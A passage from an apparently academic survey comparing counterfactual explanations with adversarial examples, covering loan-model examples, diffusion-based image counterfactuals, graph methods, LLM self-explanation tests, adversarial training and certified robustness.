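Let ε be 1.5, so that all three changes count as close. With Euclidean distance, the combined change is the counterfactual because it is the smallest. It is also an adversarial example, since the bank would approve someone who then defaults. Only the income rise would make the applicant able to repay, but it is neither a counterfactual nor an adversarial example. In Freiesleben's terms, it is only an ε-alternative.

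With L1 distance, the income rise becomes a counterfactual, but so do the pets change and every mixture of the two that adds up to 0.9. Of these infinitely many equally close counterfactuals, only the income rise alone is correct, because any change that includes pets leaves the truth rule's score below 0.

If the bank used the truth rule as its model, it would have Freiesleben's perfect classifier. The smallest Euclidean change would then be the same as the one the original model gives when the search holds pets fixed, and an applicant who made that change would repay.

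A lie can also correct a model's mistake. Suppose an applicant has an income 0.9 above average, an average number of loans and a number of pets 0.5 below average. She would repay a loan, but the model gives her a score of −1 and the bank refuses. If she falsely declares an average number of pets, her score rises to 0 and she gets the loan. She has deceived the bank, but her altered form is not an adversarial example, because the model's decision is now correct.

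### Unknown and disputed labels

A real bank has no rule for determining an applicant's true label. It never learns the true label of an applicant it refuses, let alone that of the altered applicant a counterfactual search produces. There may therefore be a definite answer to whether a counterfactual is also an adversarial example, but nobody can know it when the bank has to send its refusal letter.

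Some inputs may have no true label, and under Freiesleben's definition such inputs can't be adversarial. One example is Wachter and colleagues' student with an impossible grade average of 8.4. The model can't be wrong about this student, so by this definition the student is a harmless counterfactual, although useless as an explanation.

Browne and Swift argue that when an institution uses a model to decide on jobs, loans or bail, the output determines what happens, and there is "no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision". In other cases there is something to check against. People can compare a predicted house price with the sale price, or look at a picture to see whether it shows a tennis ball. If Browne and Swift are right, the model can't misclassify anyone when it decides on jobs, loans or bail, so these decisions can't have adversarial examples in Freiesleben's sense.

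It goes too far to say that a loan model's decisions are correct by definition. The model determines whether an applicant gets the money, but it is supposed to predict whether she will repay it, and if she borrows and defaults, the prediction was wrong. The claim has more force when the label is itself a judgement. Suppose a bank trains its model to imitate its loan officers, who have always favoured pet owners. Approving an applicant for her pets is correct if the true label is what the officers would have decided, but a mistake if the true label is repayment. Someone therefore has to decide what the model is meant to predict before anyone can say which counterfactuals are adversarial.

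### Features that predict without causing

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples come from patterns that help predict the labels in the training data. Freiesleben describes these patterns as highly predictive but not robust, because slight changes to an input can disrupt them, and adds that people don't use them to recognise things. For example, an altered panda photograph might contain a faint pattern that goes with gibbons in the training images. A network that labelled the photograph "gibbon" would then be relying on a pattern that is predictive in its training data, and the label would seem absurd only to people, who look at fur and faces.

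The network is still wrong by Freiesleben's definition, because people supply the true label and they see a panda. But the idea suggests a different cause for the mistake. More training on similar images might fix a model that had simply learned badly, but if the pattern is a real feature of the data, a model that learns from the data alone can be expected to use it. Freiesleben largely accepts this view, and thinks that the search finds adversarial examples partly because models have not learned the robust concepts that people use to tell objects apart.

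Suppose that pet owners in a bank's records repaid their loans more often because pets are expensive and mostly wealthier people keep several. The number of pets an applicant declared would then help to predict repayment, at least as long as nobody knew that the bank was counting them. But getting a pet wouldn't make an applicant wealthier or a better borrower.

Freiesleben proposes defining misclassification by this difference between predicting an outcome and causing it. An adversarial example would be a small change to causally irrelevant features that improperly alters the model's decision. Someone who knew which features affect repayment could then recognise an adversarial example without knowing the true label of every altered input.

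This test classifies the changes in the loan example correctly. The income rise passes the test. The change in pets is adversarial because pets have no effect on repayment. The combined change is also adversarial, because pets supply 0.8 of the missing 1.8 points and the bank would still refuse the loan without them.

The test can fail when a model gives too much weight to a feature that does matter. If the bank multiplied income by 3 instead of 2, a rise of 0.6 would be enough for approval. The truth rule would give −0.6, and the applicant would default. The model would be wrong even though the only feature that changed, income, does affect repayment. Checking for causally irrelevant features therefore catches only one kind of adversarial example, and it cannot replace comparing the model's prediction with the true label.

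It also requires causal knowledge that is hard to obtain. Freiesleben acknowledges that complete causal models are extremely difficult to build and that causal language may not suit individual pixels, so he suggests describing images in terms of the objects they show. He expects partial knowledge to be enough in many cases. For example, a bank doesn't need a full theory of why people default to know that falsely claiming to own a dog won't stop an applicant from defaulting.

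### What the 2026 axioms change

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) lists nine properties, or axioms, that a method for generating counterfactuals might have, and proves which combinations are possible. This analysis yields five types of counterfactual.

Amgoud and Cooper illustrate the types of reason with a classifier that suggests where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it suggests the cinema for a friend who likes reading and the mountains for one who likes skiing. Replacing reading with skiing changes the decision, but only in some circumstances, since on a mild day the skier would also go to the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper call this a credulous sufficient reason. They contrast it with a necessary reason, whose absence is enough to change the decision. Hot weather is a necessary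 reason for suggesting the beach, because the classifier suggests the beach on every hot day and on no other.

They find that nearly all existing methods produce credulous sufficient reasons. For methods that use a distance function, their definition matches Freiesleben's definition of a counterfactual as an input that changes the decision when no closer input does. They also define a version that accepts any decision-changing input within a distance τ, which is equivalent to Freiesleben's ε-alternative. They treat both versions as counterfactuals and attribute the looser one to Lewis, although Freiesleben had used Lewis's closest possible worlds to argue for the nearest input.

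These definitions do not refer to true labels. If every feature has a limited number of possible values, as Amgoud and Cooper assume, the altered features of any adversarial example form a credulous sufficient reason. Their framework therefore does not affect Freiesleben's condition about mistakes, but it weakens his case for making closeness part of the definition. It also shows that "counterfactual" covers several kinds of information, and that most methods provide the kind with the fewest guarantees.

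### Changing the model's answer and changing the world

Freiesleben also distinguishes changing a model's answer from changing the process that the model represents. A bank may truthfully tell an applicant that €5,000 more in salary and one fewer loan would have reversed its decision. If she takes five years to achieve both, the bank may then refuse her because of her age, or it may have replaced the model. The explanation was accurate about the model, but it didn't guarantee that she would be approved if she followed it.

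Attackers have a similar problem. In another of Freiesleben's examples, a postal service reads handwritten digits by machine and pays the sender €5 whenever it delivers a letter to the wrong address. An attacker can easily alter a digital image so that the model misreads it. But to collect the €5, she has to print the digit on an envelope, and the ink, the background, the angle and the postal service's camera all affect what the model receives.

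His formal definition doesn't quite fit these examples. It places an explanation or attack at the real-world level if the change alters the real outcome that the model is meant to predict, and at the model level if it alters the model's output. Suppose there are two classes and the model is right about the original. If an alteration changes the model's answer and makes it wrong, the true label must have stayed the same. This kind of adversarial example therefore cannot be at the real-world level, even if the attacker prints it and gets paid. The definition covers whether an alteration changes the real outcome, but not whether it reaches the model intact.

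The same gap appears when applicants lie about their income. Two applicants who were once average in every respect might send the bank identical forms, each giving an income 0.9 above average. One has had a pay rise and will repay, while the other has made up the figure and will default. If the true label depends only on the values on the form, neither form is an adversarial example, because someone who really had that income would repay. The definition then excludes one of the most obvious ways to cheat a bank. If the label depends on the person who sent the form, the same input has two true labels, and a model given only the form cannot classify both applicants correctly. The bank would need more evidence, such as payslips, to tell them apart.

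## Constraints that keep the search to meaningful changes

A bank can't look up the true label of an applicant who exists only as the output of a search. Researchers therefore constrain the search by penalising changes to many features, forbidding changes that nobody could make, or keeping the altered case close to real ones. These constraints make a sensible result more likely, but they can hide what the model relies on.

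### Why images produce noise

Suppose a linear model has *n* features, all with weight *w*, and an applicant is *m* points short of approval. The smallest Euclidean change that reaches approval moves every feature by *m*/(*n*·*w*). With three features, a weight of 2 and 1.8 missing points, each feature moves by 0.3 standard deviations, which anyone reading the explanation would notice. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and with the same weight and shortfall each would move by about 0.000006. Using the same weight exaggerates the contrast, because models with more inputs usually have smaller weights. But even if the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, which keeps the scores of ordinary inputs at about the same size, the change per feature also shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

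For images, the training data also covers far less of the input space. A bank's data may include most of the 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 education levels, but a search that can change any pixel in an image soon leaves the region covered by the training data.

Neighbouring pixels also usually have similar values, and a real change, such as a smile, alters thousands of them together. The usual distance functions add up the changes to individual pixels, so a smile counts as a far larger change than faint speckle. Switching from Euclidean to L1 distance doesn't help much, because the search then makes strong changes to a few pixels instead of faint changes everywhere, and a viewer learns no more from those.

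Features in a table depend on one another too, but Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat them as independent. One use of a counterfactual explanation is to check records for mistakes, and a clerk who mistypes someone's income doesn't also change their age. For that purpose, the person may need to see an odd combination of values.

### The law-school experiment

In Wachter and colleagues' law-school example, the counterfactuals depend heavily on the distance function. The model is a small neural network with 941 weights. Its inputs are grades, exam scores and race, which is coded as 0 for white students and 1 for black students. Predictions are scaled so that 0 is average, and the goal is to find the smallest change to a student's inputs that would bring the prediction to 0.

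With plain squared Euclidean distance, the search mainly changed race. It assigned values of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0 to three white students, and −0.3 and −0.4 to two black students. These values are meaningless, but the optimiser treats race as a continuous number, and changing it by one unit adds no more to the distance than changing the exam score by one point.

Attack methods usually limit each value to a sensible range, which would have removed the negative numbers but not the fractions. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept whichever result was closer to the original. This is easy with one yes-or-no feature, but ten would require 1,024 runs.

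With race fixed, the search fell back on the grade average and produced the impossible values that led Wachter and colleagues to recommend an L1 distance adjusted for each feature's spread. Its formula is

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, which is the median of the distances between each person's value and the feature's median. A few extreme values hardly affect it but can greatly inflate a standard deviation. The table shows the results for a black student with a grade average of 2.4 and an exam score of 28.5.

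| Distance function | Race can take any value | Race must be 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | Grades 2.6, exam 28.6, race −0.4 | Grades 4.8, exam 29.4, race 0 |
| Squared Euclidean, adjusted for spread | Grades 2.7, exam 37.4, race 0.2 | Grades 2.6, exam 35.7, race 0 |
| L1 divided by MAD | Grades 2.4, exam 39.3, race 0.2 | Grades 2.4, exam 35.8, race 0 |

Only the L1 distance leaves the student's grade average unchanged. The explanation is then short enough to state in one sentence: the model would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 35.8 on the exam and been white.

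The formula can fail for yes-or-no features, race in particular. If more than half of the people share the same value of such a feature, its MAD is zero, and the distance is undefined because it divides by the MAD. Users then have to choose another divisor, which determines how readily the search changes the feature.

Short explanations also leave things out. Once race had to be 0 or 1, every counterfactual for a black student changed their race to white, but none for a white student changed race. A white student who saw only their own explanation would have no reason to suspect that the model used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that if a counterfactual leaves a protected attribute unchanged, that is no evidence that the attribute didn't matter.

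### Features that people can't change

Some changes are useless as advice, however small. A search can require *x′*ₖ = *x*ₖ to lock a feature such as place of birth, or *x′*ₖ ≥ *x*ₖ for a feature that can only increase, such as age or level of education. In practice, the optimiser takes its usual step and then undoes any part of it that violates a constraint.

A third rule keeps each feature within the range of the training data. Wachter and colleagues applied it to a model that estimates the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage from eight variables. In one explanation, a woman's risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level in a two-hour test had been 154.3. Separate limits on each feature still allow impossible combinations, such as a 21-year-old with twelve pregnancies. Unlike methods with causal constraints, they also don't account for cause and effect, such as a person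 getting older while earning a degree.

According to *Counterfactual Training* (2026), the choice of which features to lock depends on where the model is used, and either the model's owner or its users might make it. Owners and users may want different things. In the three-feature loan example, locking the number of pets gives the applicant honest advice about her income and loans, but the explanation won't show her that the bank counts pets.

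### Staying close to real cases

Rules about single features can't capture everything that makes a case realistic, so many methods learn this from data. Some estimate how common each kind of case is and keep the search in regions where cases are dense. Others search the latent space of a generative model, as C-CHVAE does. A well-known example is REVISE, by Shalmali Joshi and colleagues (2019), which looks for the latent point *z* that minimises

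loss(*f*(*g*(*z*)), *y′*) + λ · cost(*g*(*z*))

where *g* is the decoder that turns *z* into a full description and *f* is the model to be explained. The search can only return what the decoder can produce, which is realistic if the decoder has learned the data well.

A realistic counterfactual can still fall in a region where no training data supports the model's prediction. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) show this in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* with a simple classifier that is right on 98% of test cases. The classifier predicts the other class in a small region near one correctly classified case, although no training case of that class lies inside the region. A search for the nearest counterfactual may well end there, and the explanation would then describe an artifact of training. A doctor using a diagnostic tool could in this way receive an explanation that isn't based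 on any existing medical case.

Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual "justified" if a continuous path leads from it to a correctly classified training case of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. To test this, they replace the path with a chain of points that all have the same prediction, each less than ε from the next. For each case, they find the nearest correctly classified training case from the other class and scatter random points throughout the neighbourhood within that distance. They keep the points that the model assigns to the other class and link any that are less than ε apart. Points linked to the training case are justified. For the remaining groups, they keep searching further out until each group connects to another training case or stops growing.

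With a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, 63% of the cases in a Boston housing dataset and 81% of those in a criminal reoffending dataset had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. On average, unjustified points made up 16% of the nearby counterfactuals in the housing data and 27% in the reoffending data. With a support vector machine, which draws smoother boundaries, the share of housing cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby fell to 29%.

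Laugel and colleagues then ran three published explanation methods on the cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Depending on the method and dataset, 63% to 100% of the explanations were justified, with the worst results on a small dataset of iris flowers. Although the pockets are common, the methods mostly avoided them on the more realistic housing and reoffending datasets, where at least 84% of the explanations were justified. A counterfactual picked at random from these neighbourhoods would be justified at most 75% of the time.

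The test can't detect a model that relies on the wrong feature. A linear model always passes, because everyone it approves is in one connected region. In the loan example, a continuous path leads from the applicant with invented pets to a real approved applicant, and the bank would approve everyone along it. Laugel and colleagues mention ongoing experiments suggesting that adversarial examples pass too. A justified counterfactual has some support in the training data, but it may still be a mistake.

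### Turning an attack into a visible change

For images, the most successful constraint has been a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise. Its developers add random noise to training images and train a network to take it out again in small steps. Starting from pure noise, the network can then produce new images. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, put such a model between an ordinary attack and the classifier. Their method, ACE, has four steps:

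1. Add a little noise to the image and have the diffusion model remove it. For small photographs of faces, they use 5 of the model's 50 steps, so the image keeps its overall structure but loses its finest patterns.
2. Give the filtered image to the classifier and calculate how each pixel of the unfiltered image should change to make the target class more likely. The gradient passes back through the classifier and all the denoising steps.
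3. Change the pixels accordingly and repeat, 50 times in all.
4. Mark the areas that changed most, restore the original image everywhere else, and use the diffusion model to blend the two.

The first three steps minimise

*L*(*F*(*x′*), *y′*) + λ · *d*(*x*, *x′*)

where *F* is the filter and *L* measures how far the classifier is from the target class *y′*. Apart from *F*, this is the familiar formula for an attack. Faint noise no longer works because the filter removes it before the classifier sees it, so the attack has to find changes that survive, such as a different mouth. The fourth step is needed because the filter also makes changes of its own. It may alter someone's hair, for example, while the attack is working on the smile.

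On celebrity photographs, ACE changed the classifier's prediction about smiling in 99.86% of cases and about age in 99.35%. On street scenes, it changed 99.9% of predictions about whether a car should drive on or slow down. It did worse on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, where it changed the prediction from zebra to sorrel horse, or the reverse, in only 47% of cases with L1 distance and 81% with Euclidean distance. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that ImageNet classifiers also rely on an image's context, so a small change to the animal may not be enough to change the prediction.

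They also tested the explanations with photographs. Many of the counterfactuals that turned "young" into "old" added a frown, so they photographed someone with and without one, and the classifier's answer changed. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier mistook high cheekbones and red cheeks for a smile. It did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up made it more confident. These are only a few photographs, but they show that the explanations were accurate about the classifier. They also show that an explanation can provide a working attack, since anyone can put on make-up.

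Later methods have made the changes more precise. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) identify the pixels that most affect the classifier at each denoising step and alter only those, which for smiles is about 5% of the image. They report success on every photograph in one set of celebrity faces, on at least 99.4% in a higher-resolution set, and on 99.7% of the zebras and horses. They list ACE's success rates as 97.6% for smiles and 77.5% for age, which are lower than the rates in the original ACE paper for what appear to be the same versions.

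MaskDiME is also over 30 times faster than DiME, an earlier diffusion method, because it estimates the clean image in a single step. According to *FiRe* (2026), such estimates can make the classifier's gradients unstable. When Guo and colleagues used the single-step estimate without their other improvements, only 55.2% of the images changed class. They also acknowledge the more basic problem that nobody has a set of correct counterfactual explanations to compare the results with.

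*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading gradient-based methods still often produce noise. Its method, DiDAE, makes changes without using gradients. A large pretrained image model converts the picture into a list of numbers *z*, and a dictionary supplies directions *v* in that space, each ideally matching one visual property. DiDAE moves along one direction at a time, *z′* = *z* + δ*v*, and a diffusion model turns the result back into a picture. This picture counts as a counterfactual only if it changes the answer of the classifier being explained. In a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, the method revealed a reliance on the view down a receding railway track. A search like this can only find properties that are in its dictionary.

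*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model so that users can switch named concepts on and off. The explanations then describe the built-in classifier, so they are of little help to someone who needs to explain a classifier already in use.

### Adding and removing links

A graph neural network classifies each node in a network, such as a person or document, from its own features and those of the nodes linked to it. Explanation methods have mostly looked for links whose removal would change the prediction, whereas attackers have mostly added links. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches.

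One example is an artificial loan dataset in which applicants need an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so a method that only deletes connections can't find a change that would get her the loan. Adding a connection to a billionaire would work but isn't realistic. ATEX-CF instead suggests adding a connection to one of her peers.

The method minimises a weighted sum of three terms. The first pushes the prediction away from the original class, the second counts the added and removed links, and the third penalises unrealistic changes to the network. The third term grows when a node's number of links changes sharply, or when its neighbours become much more or less connected to one another.

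One of the six test datasets is a network of 169,343 papers. A single paper could gain a link to almost any of the others, which is too many to try. Zhang and colleagues therefore use GOttack, an existing attack, to choose candidate links to add, and look in the node's surroundings for links to remove. The search scores each candidate link between −1 and 1. It adds links that score above 0.5, removes those below −0.5, and keeps only the strongest few edits. Once the prediction has changed, it drops any unnecessary edits.

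Zhang and colleagues compared ten methods on effectiveness, size of the change, plausibility and speed. ATEX-CF had an average rank of 2.4, and the next best method had 4.67. The two pure attacks, including GOttack, ranked last for plausibility and made the largest changes. An attack can therefore supply good candidates even if its own results make poor explanations.

Another of their experiments made adding a link use more of the budget for changes. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, ATEX-CF changed 70% of predictions when adding a link used as much of the budget as removing one. When adding a single link would have exceeded the whole budget, it changed only 42%, and the plausibility score fell from 0.71 to 0.62. Yet Zhang and colleagues point out that a paper can hardly gain citations to other papers after publication. The score measures whether the altered network has a normal shape,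 not whether anyone could make the change. Alice's advice has a similar weakness. In the artificial dataset, connections count towards approval by definition, but at a real bank a new acquaintance might improve her ability to repay no more than an invented pet would.

### Asking a language model

Language models seem to offer an alternative to constrained search, because they write fluent, realistic text and can be asked which small change would have altered their answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models this way. In one task, the model reads a person's age and education and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. There are only 1,920 combinations, so they could collect the model's answer to each one and work out the true smallest change. Two similar tasks dealt with house prices and heart disease.

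They give each altered description back to the model in a new conversation. This matters because, as *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found, a model's answer to its own counterfactual depends heavily on whether the earlier exchange is still in its context.

When asked only for a change that would alter the prediction, the models nearly always found one, but it was far too large. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, yet to get a house above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest possible house (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually proposed one too small to alter the prediction. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

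The models Mayne and colleagues tested seem to have failed because they didn't try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of one model's written reasoning, it never checked whether a change would alter its own decision, and it often referred to the decision boundary of some other model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations. The decision boundary was fairly stable in the one model they checked, where 91.4% of failed changes also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic wasn't the main problem either, because o3 always identified the closest of four cases when asked directly.

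The models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so these percentages may no longer hold. But Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, so it is risky to assume the problem has disappeared. A developer can avoid it by testing each proposed change in a new conversation until one works, which amounts to running a search again.

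### What plausibility can hide

Running the model again easily reveals a counterfactual that fails to change the prediction. A counterfactual that does change the prediction and looks convincing can still misrepresent what the model responds to, which is harder to notice.

This can happen in two ways. A generative model may add changes that don't affect the classifier's output. If wealthier applicants usually have more savings, a latent-space search will tend to raise savings along with income, even if the bank's model doesn't use savings. A constraint can also remove changes that do affect the output. ACE filters out fine patterns, which a classifier may have learned to rely on. The altered photograph still changes the classifier's answer, so the explanation is true, but it omits the smaller change that would have worked without the filter.

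*Looking in the mirror* (2025), which describes another method for images, calls explanations unfaithful when they don't match the model's exact decision logic. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, try to make faithfulness measurable. They trained a simple network to read handwritten digits and used three methods to change an image of a 9 so that the network would read it as a 7. Wachter and colleagues' search returned an image that still looked like the original 9. A method that uses an existing attack to make the model as certain as possible returned an image that resembled an adversarial example. REVISE returned a much more convincing 7. The network was highly confident about all three, so its confidence alone doesn't show which image best reflects what it has learned.

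Altmeyer and colleagues therefore distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the real cases of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from what the model has learned about that class. To find out what the model has learned, they use its energy, the negative of the raw score it gives the target class. They start from random inputs and repeatedly move them towards lower energy, adding some noise at each step, until the inputs are typical of the class under the model. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these generated inputs, and its implausibility is its average distance from real cases.

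Their method, ECCCo, looks for the *x′* that minimises

*L*(*x′*, *y′*) + λ₁ · *d*(*x*, *x′*) + λ₂ · *E*(*x′*, *y′*) + λ₃ · Ω(*x′*)

*L* is the usual classification loss and *E* is the energy. Ω penalises uncertainty through conformal prediction, which uses cases held back from training to work out which classes can't reasonably be ruled out from the model's output for a given input. The penalty grows with the number of such classes. ECCCo needs no separate generative model, so its results depend only on the classifier and the data.

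The table gives some results on California housing data. Lower numbers are better. The ordinary networks learned only to classify, while the joint energy models also learned to generate realistic cases.

| Model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues' search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
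| Joint energy models | Wachter and colleagues' search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, the most faithful counterfactuals are also the least plausible. If the measure is right, these networks have learned an unrealistic representation of the target class, and REVISE hides this by producing realistic counterfactuals. For the joint energy models, there is almost no conflict between faithfulness and plausibility, because what they have learned is closer to the real data.

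The results don't show that noise itself makes a counterfactual faithful. Wachter and colleagues' search, which minimizes only the size of the change needed to switch the class, is slightly less faithful than REVISE on both kinds of model. A tiny change shows where the decision boundary is, but it leaves the input too close to its starting point to show what the model has learned as typical of the other class.

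There are also reasons to doubt the measure. It favours ECCCo, which minimises the same energy that produces the inputs used to judge it. The differences are also tiny on the simple digit network, where unfaithfulness is 0.243 for ECCCo, 0.247 for Wachter and colleagues' search and 0.248 for REVISE.

Using the energy is a problem for models trained only to classify, because their training doesn't fully determine it. Such a model's probabilities depend only on the differences between its raw class scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a given input would change the energy but not the probabilities. Two models could therefore make identical decisions on every input and still have different "faithful" counterfactuals. This is less of a problem for joint energy models, because their training also ties the scores to how common each input is.

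*GRAIL* (2026), a study of explanations for time series, found that a more powerful generator can also make such scores misleading. It can raise measured faithfulness while blurring the distinction between realistic and unrealistic inputs that the measure depends on. The study's generator was poorly calibrated on exactly the kinds of data where its explanations scored best, so *GRAIL* reports the generator's quality separately.

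A simpler check, which requires no theory of what the model has learned, is to run the search with and without the constraint and compare the distances. In the loan example, the smallest change has a distance of 0.6 without the constraint and 0.8 when the search holds the pets feature fixed. The bank can tell from the difference that a smaller change than the one in the letter would lead to approval, and the unconstrained result shows that this change involves pets.

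## Training models whose nearest counterfactuals make sense

Constraints applied after training change which counterfactual a bank reports, but not how its model decides. If the bank leaves pets out of its letters, the model will still approve an applicant who falsely claims to own two. The alternative is to train the model so that ordinary cases no longer have meaningless counterfactuals nearby.

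### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss on past cases as small as possible. Adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues put into its standard form in 2017, places a second optimisation inside the first:

min over *w* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

For each past case *x* with true label *y*, the inner search looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the loss *L* as large as possible. The outer search then adjusts the weights *w* so that the model classifies the altered case correctly, and training repeats both searches. With a neural network, the inner search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes a small step to increase the loss and pulls any change larger than ε back to that limit.

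For a linear score, the inner problem has an exact solution, which Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) use in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*. If no feature may move by more than ε, the worst change moves every feature by exactly ε in the unfavourable direction, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the loan example the absolute weights add up to 5, so with ε = 0.1 a case must be more than 0.5 points on the correct side of the boundary to stay there.

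Adversarial training gives a feature weight only if the feature separates the classes by more than an attacker can shift it. Suppose that borrowers who repay declare 0.05 standard deviations more pets than average, and borrowers who default declare 0.05 fewer. Ordinary training gives pets some weight because they help a little. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can make a typical defaulter look better than a typical repayer on this feature, so the best weight for pets is zero, provided that pets vary independently of the other features within each group. Income would keep a weight if repayers were 0.6 standard deviations above average and defaulters 0.6 below. In images, the meaningless counterfactuals are faint changes to thousands of pixels, the kind of change that adversarial training makes ineffective.

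The method has no information about which features are meaningful. If pets separated the two groups as well as income does, the model would keep using them. The method also assumes that the true label stays the same everywhere within ε of a training example. This is false for an applicant who is just short of being able to repay, so training teaches the model to refuse people who would repay. If ε is more than half the gap between the groups on every feature, the best linear model has all its weights at zero, so it gives everyone the same answer and nobody has a counterfactual.

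### What a certificate rules out

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that we can usually say only that a specific attack on such a model failed, and that stronger attacks have broken many earlier defences. A certified defence proves that the decision stays the same for every change to the input smaller than some radius *r*, so any counterfactual must change the input by at least *r*.

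For a linear model, the certified radius is |*f*(*x*)|/‖*w*‖, which for the average loan applicant is 1.8/3 = 0.6. This is also the length of the smallest change that would get the applicant approved, so here the certificate and the counterfactual search give the same distance.

Cohen and colleagues obtain certificates for large neural networks by randomized smoothing. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and return the model's most frequent answer. If that answer has a probability of at least *p*₁ and every other answer has a probability of at most *p*₂, it can't change within

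*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, noise moves the average applicant's loan score by 1.5 points in a typical trial. The model then refuses her in 88.5% of trials, which corresponds to 1.2 standard deviations, and *R* = 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, the exact answer. For a neural network *R* is only a lower bound, and the nearest counterfactual may be much further away. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed model, so an explanation has to describe that model and not the original one.

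The certified radii for images are small. On ImageNet, a model with an ordinary accuracy of 67% classified 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. At a radius of 3, a model with an ordinary accuracy of 44% did so for 12% of images. A change of length 1 can alter 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 steps each.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, prove the connection for classifiers in general. Under their definition, which ignores the true label, an adversarial example exists within ε exactly when changing some set of features within ε reverses the decision. They use this to compute explanations with tools built for testing robustness. Their algorithm starts with every feature fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, the tool checks whether any change within ε to the released features reverses the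 decision. If one does, the algorithm fixes the latest feature again. The features still fixed at the end guarantee the decision within ε, and finding them takes at most one check per feature.

In the loan example with ε = 0.7, changing income and declared pets together can win approval at a distance of 0.64. If declared pets are held fixed, the smallest change that wins approval is 0.80, so holding them fixed is enough to guarantee refusal within 0.7.

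A certificate doesn't make the counterfactuals beyond *r* meaningful. Inventing pets alone takes a change of 0.9, well outside the certified *r* of 0.6. The certificate also doesn't show that the decision is correct, since a model can be just as stable around a mistake.

### Recognisable changes in images

Jeanneret and colleagues note that attacks on robust classifiers produce meaningful changes even without a filter like theirs. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) rely on this in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* and use no generative model. They limit the total change to an image and search within that limit for the version with the highest confidence for the target class. With a robust network, the search produces visible features of that class, while with an ordinary network it quickly reaches very high confidence but adds only fine noise.

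These images come from the same search as an attack, but Augustin and colleagues no longer call them adversarial, because once the features of another class are visible, the true class has changed or become ambiguous. The budget must be large enough to make those features visible, and a robust network requires larger changes before its prediction switches.

Training for robustness lowered accuracy on ordinary images somewhat. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ordinary network classified 96.2% of ordinary images correctly and 0% under attack. Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 gave 90.8% on ordinary images and 70.4% under attack. Augustin and colleagues' method, RATIO, also trains on unrelated images and teaches the network to assign low confidence to everything near them. Its best-balanced version reached 93.5% on ordinary images and 70.5% under attack. It also tended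 to reach high confidence only after features of the target class had appeared.

### The Delft study

Augustin and colleagues judged their counterfactuals by looking at them. Senthilkumar (2024), in the Delft University of Technology bachelor's thesis *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, measured the effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and California Housing, a tabular dataset. On each dataset, Senthilkumar trained four small networks, one in the ordinary way and three against PGD attacks of increasing strength: weak (ε = 0.05, 7 steps), medium (ε = 0.1, 13 steps) and strong (ε = 0.3, 40 steps).

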